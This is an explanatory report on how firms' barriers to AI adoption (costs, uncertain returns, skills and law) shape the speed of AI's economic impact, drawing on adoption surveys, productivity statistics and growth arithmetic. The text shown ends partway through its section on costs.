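# What barriers to AI adoption in firms imply for the speed of AI's economic impact

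## The steps between a capable AI model and economic impact

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects an economy through the firms, public bodies and individuals that use it. Before a model that can do office work adds to national output, somebody has to build a product around it, firms have to buy the product, and their staff have to use it for enough of their work that the firm produces more or spends less. Diffusion is the spread of this use across the economy over time, to more firms and to more of the work within each firm. An adoption barrier is anything that makes a firm adopt AI later or less extensively than the technology would allow. Firms commonly report cost, uncertain returns and legal risk as barriers.

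People who study AI disagree about whether such barriers will stretch its economic impact over decades, or whether more capable AI will remove them or go around them within years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect decades, a "normal technology" view they set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes that many people who work on AI hold the opposite view. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, to transform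 the world very shortly after it arrives. A firm could hire and instruct such an AI like a remote worker, so the usual obstacles would matter much less. The resulting forecasts differ widely. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years with predictions that the world economy could grow by more than 30% in a single year.

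### From capability to output

Suppose a new model can read a car accident claim file (photographs, a garage's estimate, the policy wording) and work out what the insurer owes. That is a capability, which developers usually demonstrate with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, warns against reading too much into such tests. He points out that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Reliability is a separate problem. If a model gets 95% of claims right, an insurer with 200,000 claims a year would still get 10,000 of them wrong without knowing which.

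A software company then turns the model into a product. It connects the model to the insurer's policy database and payment system, adds fraud checks and records each decision for the auditors. Making the capability available in this way is called deployment. Once the software exists, deployment can be almost instant because customers reach it over the internet.

However, people may rarely use an AI capability even when it is available to them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives an example from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with a switch that chose the thinking model automatically. The earlier low use was therefore not proof that habits change slowly, since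 a better product removed this barrier without users having to learn anything.

Adoption is the insurer's decision to use the product, and its doing so. Say that its lawyers approve a trial and 20 of its 400 claims handlers get access. In a survey of firms this insurer now counts as an adopter, even though 95% of its handlers work as they did before. Depth of use is the missing quantity: how much of the work the firm's staff do with AI, and how far the firm has rearranged that work around it. Narayanan illustrates the difference with early figures for the United States. About 40% of adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (The calculation implies that an hour of work with AI yields about a quarter more than an hour without it.)

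The effects of adoption and depth of use multiply. Suppose that six in ten insurers adopt the tool, their handlers use it for 30% of claims work, and it halves the time this work takes. The industry then saves 9% of its claims labour. If the remaining insurers adopt the tool and use it to the same extent, the saving rises to 15%. If instead only the original six in ten use it, but for 90% of their claims work, the saving rises to 27%.

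Buying more licences will not get an insurer from 30% to 90%. As long as a handler opens every file, reads the AI's summary and types in the decision, the AI saves only a little time on each claim. The larger saving comes when the software pays small, clear claims by itself and the handlers move to the disputed ones. The insurer must first clean up old policy records, rewrite its rules on who may approve a payment, retrain people, and persuade garages to send estimates in a form the software can read. Economists call such spending on data, training, software links and reorganisation complementary investment, and without it the AI does not pay off.

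Some of the necessary changes are outside the insurer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what individual users learn from changes to organisations and laws, which often require many parties to act together. They expect user behaviour to change slowly but fairly predictably, and consider institutional reform much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising it are plain.

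Even a thoroughly reorganised claims department may add little to output. The insurer can settle a claim in an hour, but the customer will still wait three weeks if the garage has no free slot until then. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that earlier software has already sped up the parts of a workflow that AI can reach, while regulation or some other outside constraint holds up the rest. They also describe arms races in legal services and scientific research, where each side uses its productivity gain against the other. The equivalent in insurance would be claimants using AI to write longer claims and insurers using AI to read them. Also, if the insurer settles the same number of claims with 100 fewer people, its costs fall at once, but national output rises only when those people produce something else.

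Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about the steps after it. For example, a record benchmark score is consistent with flat productivity statistics. Narayanan pairs each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for models, "uplift" studies (which compare people's work with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation of firms and institutions.

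### Delay, reduction and blocking

It matters whether a barrier delays a gain, reduces it or blocks it. If the insurer's lawyers need two years to confirm that the claims tool complies with data protection law, the insurer gets the whole saving, but two years late. If the law instead requires a person to check every refusal before it goes out, the saving arrives on time but is smaller for as long as the rule stands. If the law forbids software from deciding injury claims, it blocks the gain on those claims.

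Real barriers fit these types to varying degrees. Clinical trials are a fairly pure delay. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, which block a use outright while they last. Rules that require human supervision in hospitals or courtrooms are closer to a reduction. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes such rules as an artificial bottleneck, since they stop AI from fully automating a task it could otherwise do alone.

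A barrier's type can change over time. If a parliament repeals a ban after ten years, the ban only delayed adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu give the historical example of England, which tried to keep its industrial technology by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers still got workers, machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a sign that people tend to get around restrictions on very valuable technologies. However, this is only one case, and it concerns the spread of technology between countries. An insurer that could lose its licence is less able to ignore its own regulator than smugglers were to ignore English customs.

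### Why the speed of diffusion decides the growth rate

Suppose that AI would raise a country's output by 50% once firms had fully adopted it and reorganised around it. Growth compounds, so the extra growth per year, *g*, over a period of *T* years satisfies (1 + *g*)^*T* = 1.5. If the gain arrives over 10 years, *g* is about 4.1%. If it arrives over 30 years, *g* is about 1.4%. The technology and the eventual gain are the same in both cases, but after ten years output is 50% higher than it would have been without AI in the first case and about 14% higher in the second, which reaches 50% only in year 30.

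A one-off rise of this sort is a level effect. Output stays higher, but growth falls back to its old rate once the gain has arrived. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Most of this is a level effect, and growth returns to its trend when adoption saturates. The rest is a growth effect of 0.04 percentage points a year, which arises because the sectors most exposed to AI also tend to have faster productivity growth and their weight in the economy changes. At that rate it takes about 25 years to add 1% to output. The group warns that it had little data on AI's early effects and that new data could change the estimates significantly.

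Explosive growth is growth of the whole economy at about 30% a year or more. According to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year it would double every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu's exact definition requires world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes rapid recoveries from a disaster.

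A level effect can temporarily make growth explosive, even without a growth effect, if it is large enough and arrives fast enough. The table applies the formula above to gains of different sizes, leaving out the growth the economy would have had without AI.

| Total rise in output | Extra growth a year if it takes 10 years | Extra growth a year if it takes 30 years | Longest period that still gives 30% a year |
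|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.5 years |
| Doubling | 7.2% | 2.3% | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold | 26% | 8.0% | 8.8 years |
| Hundredfold | 58% | 17% | 17.6 years |

The hundredfold row is based on more than a round number, since Erdil and Besiroglu get a rise of that size in a simple growth model where AI does nine tenths of all tasks at almost no cost. They concede that even a gain this large could be spread over so many years that growth never becomes explosive. In the table, the limit for a hundredfold gain is between 17 and 18 years.

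The table shows average growth. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so growth would be above average in the middle years and below it at either end.

A delay also has to be uneven across firms to slow growth. If every firm starts five years late, the same surge in growth comes five years later and just as fast, but if some firms start at once and others wait 25 years, the surge is spread out. A reduction shrinks the gain itself. Rules that cut the gain from 50% to 20% lower the extra growth over ten years from 4.1% to 1.8% a year, and the lost output does not come back while the rules last.

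### Timelines to a capability and timelines to an effect

In discussions of AI, "timelines" can mean forecasts of when AI will gain certain capabilities or forecasts of when it will change the economy. For example, one forecaster may predict when a model will first settle insurance claims as well as an experienced handler, while another may predict when insurers will employ half as many handlers as they do now. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that computer scientists typically forecast capabilities, while economists typically forecast economic change. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both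 be right.

Some common terms blur the distinction between AI's capabilities and its economic impact. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson cites a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, who uses "transformative AI" for AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20% to 30% a year, although the term sounds like a kind of machine. Anyone who predicts a date for transformative AI in this sense is also assuming something about how quickly AI will spread through the economy, whether or not they state it.

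In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list this gap as an example of how much the wording of a question changes the answers. The 69 years are therefore a poor measure of how long diffusion takes.

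Sarma and colleagues report that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will follow the same timeline, because software spreads almost instantly and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. If it can, the delay depends partly on how capable the AI is, so forecasters can't date the economic effect by adding a fixed number of years to the date a capability appears.

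## How far and how deeply firms have adopted AI

By autumn 2026, survey estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from a quarter to nearly nine tenths, depending on which firms the survey covered and what it counted as use. The best survey of all US firms gives the lowest figure. Adoption is rising on every measure that goes back a year or more. Far fewer surveys measure depth of use, but those that do show that most adopters use AI for a small part of their work.

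### How many firms use AI

The main American source on AI adoption by firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 firms every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 20,000 of them, or one in ten, were replying to each round at the end of 2025. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025.

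Those early figures covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which would exclude a builder whose office drafts emails with a chatbot. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to between 17% and 18%. The two series are not comparable, and a chart that joins them shows a surge caused by the new wording.

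Adoption has also grown under the new question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 19.8% in the round that closed on 3 May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows a rise from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. This rise of about seven points took almost eleven months, whereas the change of wording had added about as much at once.

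An executive order then led the Bureau to change the wording again. From 19 October it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share fell to 24.2% in the first round after the change and rose to 25.0% in the second, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison averaged six survey rounds up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. In February, the share for the largest firms was about 30%. A widely shared chart from September 2025 had shown their use slipping from 14% to 12% under the old question, but this apparent slowdown was either very brief or just noise. Use also varies by industry. In May, the share was 39.7%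 in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% in retail.

Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, measures adoption from payments rather than survey answers. It counts a customer as an adopter if the customer paid for an AI product that month. The share of adopters was 55.9% in September 2026, in a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), and 56.8% in October (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). The index misses some users because it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software (St. Louis Fed, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). However, Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance and may adopt early (Epoch AI, *After the ChatGPT Moment*). Since the index is more than twice the Census figure, the overcount from this skew is probably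 much larger than the undercount from missing users.

British figures vary almost as much. Technopolis, one of two contractors for the government's first AI adoption survey, found that 16% of UK businesses used at least one AI technology between February and May 2025. The second wave consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share had doubled to 32%. The government did not publish these results until late October.

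A separate business survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. A British Chambers of Commerce survey found that 54% of firms used AI, up from 35% a year earlier, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026).

The highest figures come from surveys of managers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, found that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation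 regularly used AI in at least one business function, but more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Source | Firms covered | What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from the US Census survey | All US firms with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Kharazian | US customers of Ramp | A payment for an AI product that month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
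| Ingham, on the UK government survey | UK businesses | Use of at least one AI technology | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | UK firms with 10 or more employees | Use of at least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| IT Brief UK, on the Chambers of Commerce survey | UK firms, 94% of them small or medium-sized | Active use of AI | Published March 2026 | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, through their executives | Current use of AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
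| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations in 97 countries, many of them large | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

### Why the figures differ

Surveys can measure AI adoption by the share of firms that use AI or by the share of employees who work at those firms. Allen notes that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. If an economy had 99 firms with five employees each and one firm with 500, and only the large firm adopted AI, the adoption rate would be 1% of firms but about half of employees.

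*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Both rates were calculated from a special supplement to the Census survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The weighted rate is a better guide to economic impact because large firms employ most of the workforce. It is probably well above 32% by now, since adoption among the largest firms has risen by about ten percentage points since February.

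Weighting explains only part of the gap. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, the American part of the four-country study, put the share of US workers employed by adopters at 78%. Allen thinks the gaps between the surveys come mainly from differences in their samples and in what they count. The 32% and 78% figures are both weighted by employment and refer to roughly the same months, so most of the remaining 46-point gap probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question.

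Measured adoption depends heavily on what the survey asks. When the Census supplement asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, instead of whether the business used it in a function, the weighted share was 41%. Allen suggests that firms may also read the Census question as referring to substantial use, as it originally did. About a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, while executives may feel pressure to say that it does.

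Employees also sometimes use AI on their own initiative. In another survey that Allen cites, 41% of US workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it.

These figures are all correct, but they suit different purposes. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work. A Ramp payment is weaker evidence of use than it looks because, as Benaich notes, a firm can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open.

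### How much of their work adopters do with AI

The Census supplement asked about 15 business functions, such as finance, human resources and customer service. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of them, most often in sales and marketing. Workers mainly used it to write, analyse documents and search for information. Two thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take any over.

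In Britain, the number of firms using AI has grown much faster than the depth of use. According to the ONS, the share of firms using AI almost tripled between September 2023 and June 2026, while the average number of AI technologies per adopter rose from 1.4 to 1.6. That number is a rough proxy for depth, because a firm that runs its whole back office on one language model counts as using only one technology. The ONS therefore began asking firms directly how extensively they use AI. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more employees said "extensively", and 15% said that more than half of their employees use AI in their daily work. Since 35% of British firms of that size have adopted AI, about 3.5% of all firms of that size use it extensively. These questions are new, and many large firms were unsure how to answer.

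Hours of use are a better guide to AI's effect on output than the share of people who use it. In the four-country survey, more than two thirds of executives used AI in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Chief executives and finance directors are not typical workers, though, and a programmer may use AI all day.

Allen reports survey data showing that 12% of US workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, up from about 9% a year earlier. The share who used it at all grew at the same rate, from 31% to 41%, so about 29% of users were daily users in both years. More workers therefore used AI, but there is no sign that the typical user relied on it more often. The survey cannot show whether each session accomplished more.

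A few of Ramp's customers spend far more on AI than the rest. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, less than the price of a typical single-user subscription. Among the top 1% of spenders the median was $10,200, more than 600 times as much. Kharazian calculates that this top 1%, mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, accounts for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, so use can grow quickly in a new department once the product works.

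Spending is an imperfect measure of how deeply firms have adopted AI because prices are falling, so a firm could double its use without its bill going up much. The average price per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill for AI) fell by 21% in one month, according to Kharazian, and token volume is growing faster than spending.

There is also little sign so far that AI works unsupervised at most firms. Stevens (2026) examined which days of the week Ramp's customers use AI in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*. Agents that worked around the clock would push Sunday's share of weekly use towards a seventh, or 14%. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are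 good evidence that employees start the work but weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an engineer could give an agent ten hours of work on Tuesday morning and not check it until Wednesday without changing the weekly pattern.

In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Respondents decide for themselves what "scaling" means, so the change in these shares is more informative than their level.

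Few firms notice an effect from AI, which isn't surprising when use is this shallow. In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives reported no impact of AI on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The Census supplement gave a similar result for jobs. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of respondents saw no change in total employment because of AI, while 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

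However, executives who report "no impact" on productivity may have missed a small gain. At the rate implied by Narayanan's American figures, staff who use AI for 4% of their hours would raise output per employee by only about 1%. Prices or one large order can easily change sales per employee by more than that in a year, so an executive could not detect the effect.

Bonney and colleagues report that firms that use AI in more functions and tasks, and invest more in changing their operations around it, tend to perform better commercially. Firms that use AI in more functions and make more of these investments are also more likely to have cut jobs because of it. Once those two factors are taken into account, workers' use of AI in individual tasks has no clear link to job cuts. These are correlations, and successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI. Still, the pattern is consistent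 with gains that depend more on complementary investment than on access to a chatbot.

### Whether firms can predict their own adoption

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), compares these forecasts with what happened. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to the forecast. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in the last quarter of 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did.

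Highfill and Samuels think firms may have learned to judge what they can use AI for, but want a longer series before they call it a trend. More recent data suggest that firms now slightly underestimate their future use. According to the Census Bureau, 20% to 23% of firms expected between December 2025 and May 2026 to use AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by the start of October. Firms in finance and professional services had already underestimated their adoption in the earlier comparison.

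The test is encouraging but narrow. It compares national totals, so firms that planned to adopt AI but didn't are offset by firms that adopted it without planning to. It also covers only six months and measures only whether a firm uses AI at all.

This evidence therefore does little to support the three-year forecasts in the four-country survey. The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed workers in the United States, who expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%, so at least one of the two groups is wrong about whether employment will rise or fall.

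Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2016 to 2018 matched what later happened in their industries. Industries where many firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services later had relatively fast productivity growth. Where firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant fall. The data were coarse and the AI predated ChatGPT, so this is at most weak evidence that firms' intentions are a poor guide to economic effects.

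### Whether this is fast

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster. On that trend, a technology released in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six months more to reach 30%.

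The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Epoch AI acknowledges. It compares individuals' use of ChatGPT with households' adoption of earlier technologies, which are mostly consumer electronics. The fitted trend leaves out the internet because the data stop in 2005, before the internet had reached 70% of households. Still, ChatGPT exceeded the trend by so much that better data probably wouldn't reverse the result for consumers. Firms also seem to have adopted AI quickly by this standard, since a quarter of them used it, on the strict Census measure, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

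One study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the study doesn't account for how many hours people used each technology or how much more a computer cost. A family that bought a PC in 1984 had made a large investment and probably meant to use it, whereas anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free. They therefore think it quite possible that AI has spread more slowly than the PC, after adjusting for intensity of use.

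ChatGPT's early growth illustrates the distinction between deployment and diffusion. It could reach 100 million users in two months because those people already had computers, phones and internet connections, which had taken decades to spread. Epoch AI's own figures partly fit this reading. In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid for it, and the rest mostly used weaker models.

Epoch AI has evidence that AI use was becoming more intensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's token volume grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024, while the number of ChatGPT users grew about threefold. Token volume per user may therefore have grown up to twentyfold, but some of this growth could come from models writing longer answers, and a few heavy users could account for most of the rest.

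Later revenue data suggest a similar mix of fast growth and concentration. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses that use the payment company Stripe. Their combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, while the index for the typical AI business rose by 41%. Growth slowed to an annual rate of about 80% in the latest quarter. At the median Ramp customer, AI spending rose by only 93 cents per employee in October.

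The two sides are largely measuring different things, and both are partly right. AI has reached people and firms unusually quickly, but nobody has shown that firms are reorganising their work around it unusually quickly, except perhaps in software engineering. Neither side compares the depth of AI use in firms today with the depth of PC or internet use when those technologies were the same age, which would settle the matter.

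### What the national productivity figures show

If AI were already making firms much more productive, labour productivity, or output per hour, should be growing faster. It did grow fairly quickly in the United States in 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a summary of the official release, reports that labour productivity outside farming was 2.8% higher in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, and 2.2% higher in 2025 as a whole than in 2024.

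In March 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average annual productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. Productivity in 2025 as a whole grew no faster than that average, even though the cycle began at the end of 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, and few firms used AI for most of it. The fourth-quarter comparison is more favourable, but quarterly figures vary widely. The annualised rate fell from 5.2% in the third quarter to 2.8% in the fourth.

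Part of the improvement came from revisions. The BLS lowered its count of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The revised figures are probably more accurate, but they show how much measured productivity can change without any change in what firms did.

An AI effect as large as executives expect would be hard to see in such data. The American executives' forecast of 2.25% over three years is about 0.75 percentage points a year, only slightly more than the 0.6-point gap between the two growth rates for 2025. Weak figures would not prove that AI is useless either, because firms may be spending time and money on reorganisation that raises productivity only later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

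Growth of 2% to 3% rules out a very large effect of AI on the US economy up to the end of 2025, unless something else was reducing productivity just as strongly. About 18% of US firms used AI at that point, and the share has since risen to 25%.

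## How costs, uncertain returns and law slow a firm's decision

By the Census Bureau's measure, three quarters of US firms still did not use AI in autumn 2026. Some have no work that AI could do. Others might profit from AI but are too small to recover the cost of setting it up, want to see how other firms get on first, or cannot tell who would be liable for the AI's mistakes. The resulting delays vary widely in length.

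### The reasons firms give

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports the answers for North Carolina, whose firms closely track the national average. By far the most common reason, given by 63% of these firms, was that AI did not apply to their business. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the share of firms without plans at 56.4%, so about 36% of all firms in the state said AI did not apply to them.

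British firms gave much the same answer. Ingham reports an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that develops AI, which found that 38% of all businesses in the government's 2026 survey said AI was not relevant to them. A year earlier, 51% had said so. That fall of 13 percentage points is nearly as large as the 16-point rise in adoption, so many firms that answered "not relevant" were probably judging the products they knew. A roofer's work is the same as in 2025, for example, but he may since have seen a tool that writes quotes. However, the figures do not show whether the firms that changed their minds are the ones that adopted AI.

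Firms that have looked at AI more closely name other obstacles. Most European companies that considered AI and decided against it lacked the skills, according to Eurostat data reported by AI World, and uncertainty about legal consequences was the second most common obstacle. Small British firms that already use business software told YouGov they worried most about reliability. The ONS got much lower percentages when it asked firms with at least ten employees whether anything had prevented or delayed adoption in the past three months.

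| Source | Firms asked | Doubts about use or returns | Skills and knowledge | Cost | Law, privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | 63% say it does not apply | 22% lack knowledge, 6% lack skilled workers | 7% | 22% (privacy or security) |
| Ingham | UK businesses | 65% of non-adopters see no clear business case or proven return | 67% of adopters, 78% of firms planning to adopt | – | – |
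| ONS | UK firms with 10 or more employees | – | Up to 18%, depending on size | 7% to 14%, depending on size | Regulation less common than cost |
| AI World | European companies that considered AI but did not proceed | – | 70.3% | – | Legal uncertainty second |
| YouGov | Small UK firms that use business software | 65% doubt reliability | 29% (training) | 30% (switching) | 33% (regulation), 51% (data) |

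Firms probably meet these barriers one after another. An owner who thinks AI is irrelevant never asks for a quote, which would explain why only 7% of firms without plans name cost as a barrier. Low figures for cost and law are therefore weak evidence that these barriers are small. Both may hold back more firms as more of them get far enough towards adoption to face these problems.

Some firms neither use AI nor report any barrier to it. The ONS found that 41% of firms with at least ten employees had met no barriers, but only 35% of firms that size use AI, so at least 6% are in this group. They may not have thought about using it. According to MIT Sloan, the management researcher Kristina McElheran thinks inertia and adjustment costs may be the biggest barriers, as they were for word processors and double-entry bookkeeping.

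Firms that use AI or are about to complain most often about a lack of skills. The British government survey counts a poor understanding of what AI could be used for as a lack of skills, so this barrier overlaps with the lack of a business case. Management is also part of the problem, since the ONS has found that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. A missing skill delays a firm until it hires or trains someone. About 62% of the British firms that lack AI expertise are training or retraining their existing staff.

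### Fixed costs and the minimum scale

Connecting AI to a firm's records and checking that it works costs roughly the same whether the firm uses it for a hundred tasks or a million. A small firm may have too little work to recover that cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, which a camera and image-recognition software could do instead. The bakery could save at most 5 × 6% × $48,000, or about $14,000 a year. Such a system costs far more than that.

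A larger bakery could justify the system. Suppose it costs $100,000 to set up, lasts five years and needs $10,000 a year to run. That comes to $30,000 a year, leaving out interest. Each baker's checking is worth $2,880 a year, so a bakery needs at least 11 bakers for the system to pay for itself. The Brookings article calls this threshold the minimum viable scale. If the system cost half as much, six bakers would be enough.

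The article summarises a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who did this calculation for the whole US economy. They used a government database of occupations to find 414 tasks that computer vision could take over, and asked people who do this work how accurate a system would have to be. From the answers, they estimated the cost of building each system, including the "last mile" of adapting a general model to one firm's needs, and compared it with the wages the system would save. Automating 80% of the tasks was technically feasible, but the tasks that were also worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay.

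Even very large firms were too small to automate some tasks profitably. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and one with more than a million would still have left 15% of it to people.

The study also found that costs must fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. Some tasks would justify a $100 million system, others would not justify a $1,000 one, and the rest fall in between. Even if costs halved every year, which is very fast, each year would therefore add only about as many tasks worth automating as the year before. On this account, exponential progress leads to steady growth in automation instead of a sudden jump.

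However, a supplier that sells one system to a whole industry can combine the work of all its customers. A hundred small bakeries together spend $1.4 million a year on checking ingredients. The researchers estimated that if suppliers did this everywhere and charged competitive prices, automation would be worthwhile for up to 88% of the pay instead of 23%.

The market has since moved in that direction. The ONS found that British firms most commonly get AI by using free software or buying a finished product. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between AI adoption and capital spending at large US companies, which is consistent with most of them renting AI instead of building it. Adapting software to one firm has probably become cheaper as well. In the McKinsey survey that Tinkoff and colleagues report, 32% of respondents said their organisation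 had decided against buying some software because it could build the software in-house with AI coding tools.

The 23% figure is therefore out of date. It is based on 2022 wages and on image-recognition systems that each firm adapted at its own expense. It also counts saved wages as the only benefit, although a firm may use AI to do things it could never have paid people to do. The threshold still exists, but it now applies mainly to work that a supplier cannot do once for all its customers, such as cleaning up a firm's old records or linking the AI to the firm's payment system.

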